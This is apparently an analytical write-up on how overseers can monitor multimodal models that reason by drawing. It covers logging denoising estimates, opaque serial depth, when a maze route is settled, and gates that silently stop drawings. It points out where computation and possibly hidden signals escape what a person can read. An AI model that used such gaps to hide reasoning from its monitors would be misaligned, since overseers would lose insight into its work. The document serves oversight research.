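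Mazes should be more predictable than photographs. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) finds low entropy in plain areas such as solid colours and higher entropy in objects and structures. In a maze, higher entropy might therefore mark the walls and the line. But *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) finds that for some prompts the high-entropy tokens are mainly in the background, and that sharp changes in entropy between neighbouring positions mark structure more reliably. Both papers study ordinary picture generation, so the idea that entropy peaks where a maze route forks is still a guess.

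An overseer can test for a fork directly by cutting the token list after position $i$, having the model redraw the rest 50 times, and counting the routes:

$$P_i = P(\text{route A} \mid x, k_1, \ldots, k_i).$$

Suppose two routes separate in the tenth row of the grid. If $P_i$ stays near 0.5 until the model reaches that row and then jumps towards 0 or 1, sampling the tokens in that row determined the route. If $P_0$ is already close to 1, the maze and the opening text determined it before the drawing began. A jump at a token far from the fork would be harder to explain and a reason to look for information that the visible line doesn't show.

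#### Denoising

With BAGEL or ThinkMorph, the readable part of the record is the clean estimate at each step, $\hat{x}_0^{(t)} = x_t - t\,v$, decoded to pixels. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture, 49 of these estimates contain 3.2 million numbers before decoding, which take up only about 6 megabytes at 16-bit precision.

The estimates are more than a side view of the process. A plain sampler moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t-\Delta}$ by subtracting $\Delta v$. Substituting $v = (x_t - \hat{x}_0^{(t)})/t$ gives

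$$x_{t-\Delta} = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{t}\right) x_t + \frac{\Delta}{t}\,\hat{x}_0^{(t)},$$

so each new state is a blend of the previous one and the current estimate. Everything that the network contributes to the picture enters through these estimates. When the software uses guidance, the operator should log two versions. The one computed from the guided velocity shows where the drawing is heading, and the one from the unguided velocity shows what the model predicted by itself.

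### Counting the computation between recorded points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure of how much reasoning could take place between two entries in such a log. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points interpretable by a person. A rough version depends only on the number of transformer layers, $L$, which differs between models.

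In Chameleon, the chain of computation from one token to the next is at most $L$ layers long. Attention to earlier positions doesn't lengthen it, because each layer uses only what the layer below computed at those positions. ThinkMorph runs 49 denoising steps before it has a finished picture, and each step starts from the result of the last, so its chain is $49L$ layers long. Guidance adds up to two more predictions per step, but these can run in parallel, so they add computation without lengthening the chain.

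*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) numbers the 40 layers of the video model Wan2.2 from 0 to 39. A run of 40 steps therefore performs 1,600 layer computations in sequence.

The comparison depends on what the overseer can read:

| What the overseer can read | Chameleon, one picture | ThinkMorph, one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, or the clean estimate at every step | $L$ | $L$ |
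| Every token, but only the finished denoised picture | $L$ | $49L$ |
| Only finished pictures | $1{,}024L$ | $49L$ |

Discrete tokens look far more transparent in the middle row, and that may even be the right row to use under the rules that Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count an output as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating media that people understand, and if later training neither adds new kinds of output nor passes gradients through the output as though it were a hidden state. They include image patches among such media, though they call multimodal reasoning "somewhat more fraught".

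But a Chameleon token stands for one small square out of 1,024, and a person can't tell from it where a route is going. If an overseer can learn only from whole pictures, the bottom row applies, and Chameleon makes about 21 times as many passes as ThinkMorph between points that a person can read. The count is also only an upper limit on how long a hidden chain of reasoning could be, because most of those layers may only work out texture.

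Whether the top row applies to denoising can be tested by experiment. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports an equivalent test for text, on a model that writes by refining a block of tokens over up to 48 steps. If nobody can interpret the states between steps, the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time, but if people can interpret them, the ratio falls to 1.1. The researchers therefore reduced the vectors that pass between steps to the few most probable tokens at each position. With eight tokens per position, the model did as well on their benchmarks as before.

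The same test would work for pictures. At every step, the software would decode the clean estimate to an 8-bit picture, re-encode it and blend the result into the next state. If ThinkMorph still solved as many mazes, everything it needed beyond the starting noise would have passed through pictures that a person could view.

A person may be able to read each snapshot and still not understand why the picture changed between them. Engels and colleagues treat explaining the process as a separate and harder problem, because every position in the block can change at every step. For example, a person might see the route take the left corridor in one snapshot and the right corridor in the next without learning why it changed.

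### How many steps a route needs

Lu and colleagues measured how much denoising ThinkMorph needs to draw a useful route. They kept the opening text and the starting noise the same and changed only the number of steps:

| Denoising steps | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 57.8% |
| 8 | 69.7% |
| 49 | 72.2% |

The difference between 8 and 49 steps is small enough to be chance.

ThinkMorph solved more mazes with the one-step pictures than with a clean copy of the input (27.3%), even though the one-step pictures show no legible path. Some of them may have contained a faint route. Otherwise, the model was getting something from them that people can't see, which would be worth checking with the tests for hidden signals.

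In an 8-step run, the sampler still goes all the way from noise to a finished picture, but it takes larger steps than in a 49-step run. The accuracies therefore show that eight passes are usually enough to produce a route, but they don't show that a 49-step run has chosen its route by step 8.

Answers from the 8-step and 49-step versions agree 65.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for two full runs from different noise. This is evidence that the route takes shape early, because if the extra steps often changed it, the 8-step and 49-step versions should agree less often than the two full runs.

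However, some of that agreement must arise because both versions found the correct route, not because one route survived. This effect can be large. In the video model Wan-R1, 8-step videos traced the same route as full videos on 69.4% of mazes, whether the two started from the same noise or different noise.

On 38.8% of the mazes, ThinkMorph gave different moves across full runs when only the starting noise changed. A little of this may come from randomness in the text after the picture, but in many cases the maze and the opening text evidently did not determine the route, and the noise did. A single picture is therefore evidence of what happened in that run. To learn how the model tends to solve a maze, an overseer has to have it draw the picture several times. Correct routes tend to recur while wrong ones vary, so the spread of routes also shows where the model is unsure.

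Lu and colleagues use this to raise accuracy. Their method makes 8-step sketches from fresh noise until three lead to the same answer. It solved 80.3% of the mazes with about 39 denoising steps in total, compared with 71.7% for one full drawing. If a product worked this way, each answer would come from a vote over roughly five sketches, and a viewer who saw only one could not tell how close the vote was.

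### Looking inside a single run

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, timed the decision more directly, by decoding the clean estimate during full runs. Wan2.2 had to make a video of an elf crossing a grid to reach a gift without stepping into a frozen lake. For each estimate, the researchers recorded how much motion each cell contained. With $\mathbf{m}^{(t)}$ as the list for step $t$ and $\mathbf{m}^{(T)}$ as the list for the finished video, they computed

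$$C = \frac{\mathbf{m}^{(t)} \cdot \mathbf{m}^{(T)}}{\lVert \mathbf{m}^{(t)} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{m}^{(T)} \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the motion is spread over the cells in the same proportions. On 163 mazes of 4 by 4 cells, the average was 0.93 at step 5 of 40 and almost 1 at step 10. This is an average similarity, not the share of videos whose route stayed the same. Small mazes also leave little room for routes to differ, but Newman and colleagues report the same pattern on larger grids.

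The early estimates are also clear enough for a program to score. One program, given the positions of the elf, the goal and the lakes, scored the estimates at step 5. On the smallest mazes, the two runs it scored highest succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for randomly chosen runs. An overseer could use a similar program to flag a path heading through a wall long before the drawing is finished.

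In another experiment, the researchers added noise back to a partly finished video and let the model continue. The new route differed little from the old one, with a diversity score of at most 25%, compared with 68% between videos from different starting noise. The starting noise therefore strongly influences the route, even when the first estimates are too blurred to show that route.

### Routes that appear early and then fade

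Early estimates often show several solutions at once. Wang, Cai and colleagues decoded them from a version of Wan2.2 fine-tuned for visual reasoning. When a robot had to cross a maze, both an upper and a lower route were visible at first, and the upper one gradually disappeared. Other estimates showed several possible moves in noughts and crosses, or one object in several overlapping orientations. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand and found competing solutions in 72% of them. The rest were mostly simpler tasks where the model went straight to one answer.

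Xu and colleagues applied the same method to SenseNova-U1, which alternates text and images and is therefore closer to ThinkMorph. Its early estimates also contained several candidate paths in the same image before one remained. They show this in selected examples and don't count how often it happens. Still, a finished maze with a single path can omit alternatives that were visible a few steps earlier.

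It is less clear that the model was comparing those alternatives. Flow matching trains the network to minimise squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is an average. For an ideally trained network,

$$v = \mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_0 \mid x_t], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{x}_0^{(t)} = x_t - t\,v = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t].$$

The estimate is then the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the current noisy one. If half of them have the line in the left corridor and half in the right, the estimate will show two faint lines, even if the network never compares the two routes.

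Wang, Cai and colleagues argue that this is more than ordinary blur, because the candidates make sense as solutions and the fine-tuned model produces more of them than general video models do. But a network that has learned the task would also average over sensible solutions, so ordinary blur could explain both observations. It is safer to read the faint lines as showing which routes were still possible given what the network could detect at that step. This information is useful to an overseer and is missing from the finished picture.

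Their interventions do show that the solution builds up over the steps. Replacing the whole video with noise at a single step cut the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame at every step did much less damage. The damage was greatest around steps 20 to 30, later than the point where Newman and colleagues found the route in place. The two results come from different tasks and measurements, so an overseer cannot assume that either timing holds for another model.

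The model also does some of the work within a step, where no estimate shows it. Wang, Cai and colleagues used a task in which the model had to pick out an object. They ran the first denoising step on two arrangements of objects and copied one layer's activations from one run into the other. When that layer was one of those from about 15 to 35, the copying could make the model pick the other object.

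Further training can also change when the model settles on an answer. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller Wan2.2 model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results. Before this training, the model settled on a wrong blue answer to one colour puzzle within the first few of 30 steps. Afterwards, it started with a wrong purple answer, began to change it at step 6 and finished with the correct pink. This is a single example, but an operator who logs only the first few steps because the answer used to be settled by then should check whether it still is after each round of training.

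### Stopping a drawing that looks unhelpful

Early steps also contain hints about whether a picture will help the model answer. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Guides You How to Draw*, built a gate called AdaViG for two fine-tuned versions of BAGEL, Bagel-Zebra-CoT and BAGEL-Canvas, and tested it on mathematics problems. At step 5 of 50, it measures how much attention the positions of the half-drawn picture pay to earlier parts of the context. Writing $m$ for that attention, the two signals are

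$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{m(\text{text})}{m(\text{text}) + m(\text{input image})}, \qquad \mathcal{F} = m(\text{input image, vision-encoder tokens}).$$

A high $\mathcal{I}$ means that the drawing relies more on the written reasoning than on the input image. A low $\mathcal{F}$ means that the model attends little to what the input image shows. The gate stops the drawing only if both are low, which for BAGEL-Canvas means $\mathcal{I}$ below 0.6 and $\mathcal{F}$ below 0.01. The software then discards the unfinished latent, and the model goes back to writing.

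Across five benchmarks, the gate raised BAGEL-Canvas's average accuracy from 47.1% to 50.5% and Bagel-Zebra-CoT's from 43.9% to 47.0%. Drawing less often does not explain the gain. On MathVista, BAGEL-Canvas scored 77.9% without the gate and 81.3% with it, but 77.4% when the software stopped half of its drawings at random and 76.9% when it drew nothing. The attention pattern at step 5 therefore carries some information about the picture's value. Deciding at a later step was more accurate but saved less computation.

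Gao and colleagues also claim that a picture's usefulness depends on the reasoning that leads up to it, as well as on the problem. They sampled 16 attempts at each problem and compared the results with text-only reasoning. On 40.5% of the problems, drawing helped in at least one attempt and hurt in at least one other. Random variation in the text could produce much the same pattern, so comparing repeated text-only runs with each other would be a useful control.

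For oversight, the two signals are best used to choose which drawings to inspect. They measure where attention goes, not whether the picture follows the text, and the models in UReason attended to their conclusions but often drew something else. When the gate stops a drawing, no picture reaches the context or the screen, so the transcript looks as if the model had never begun one. An operator who uses such a gate should save both signals and the decoded estimate from step 5 whenever it stops a drawing.
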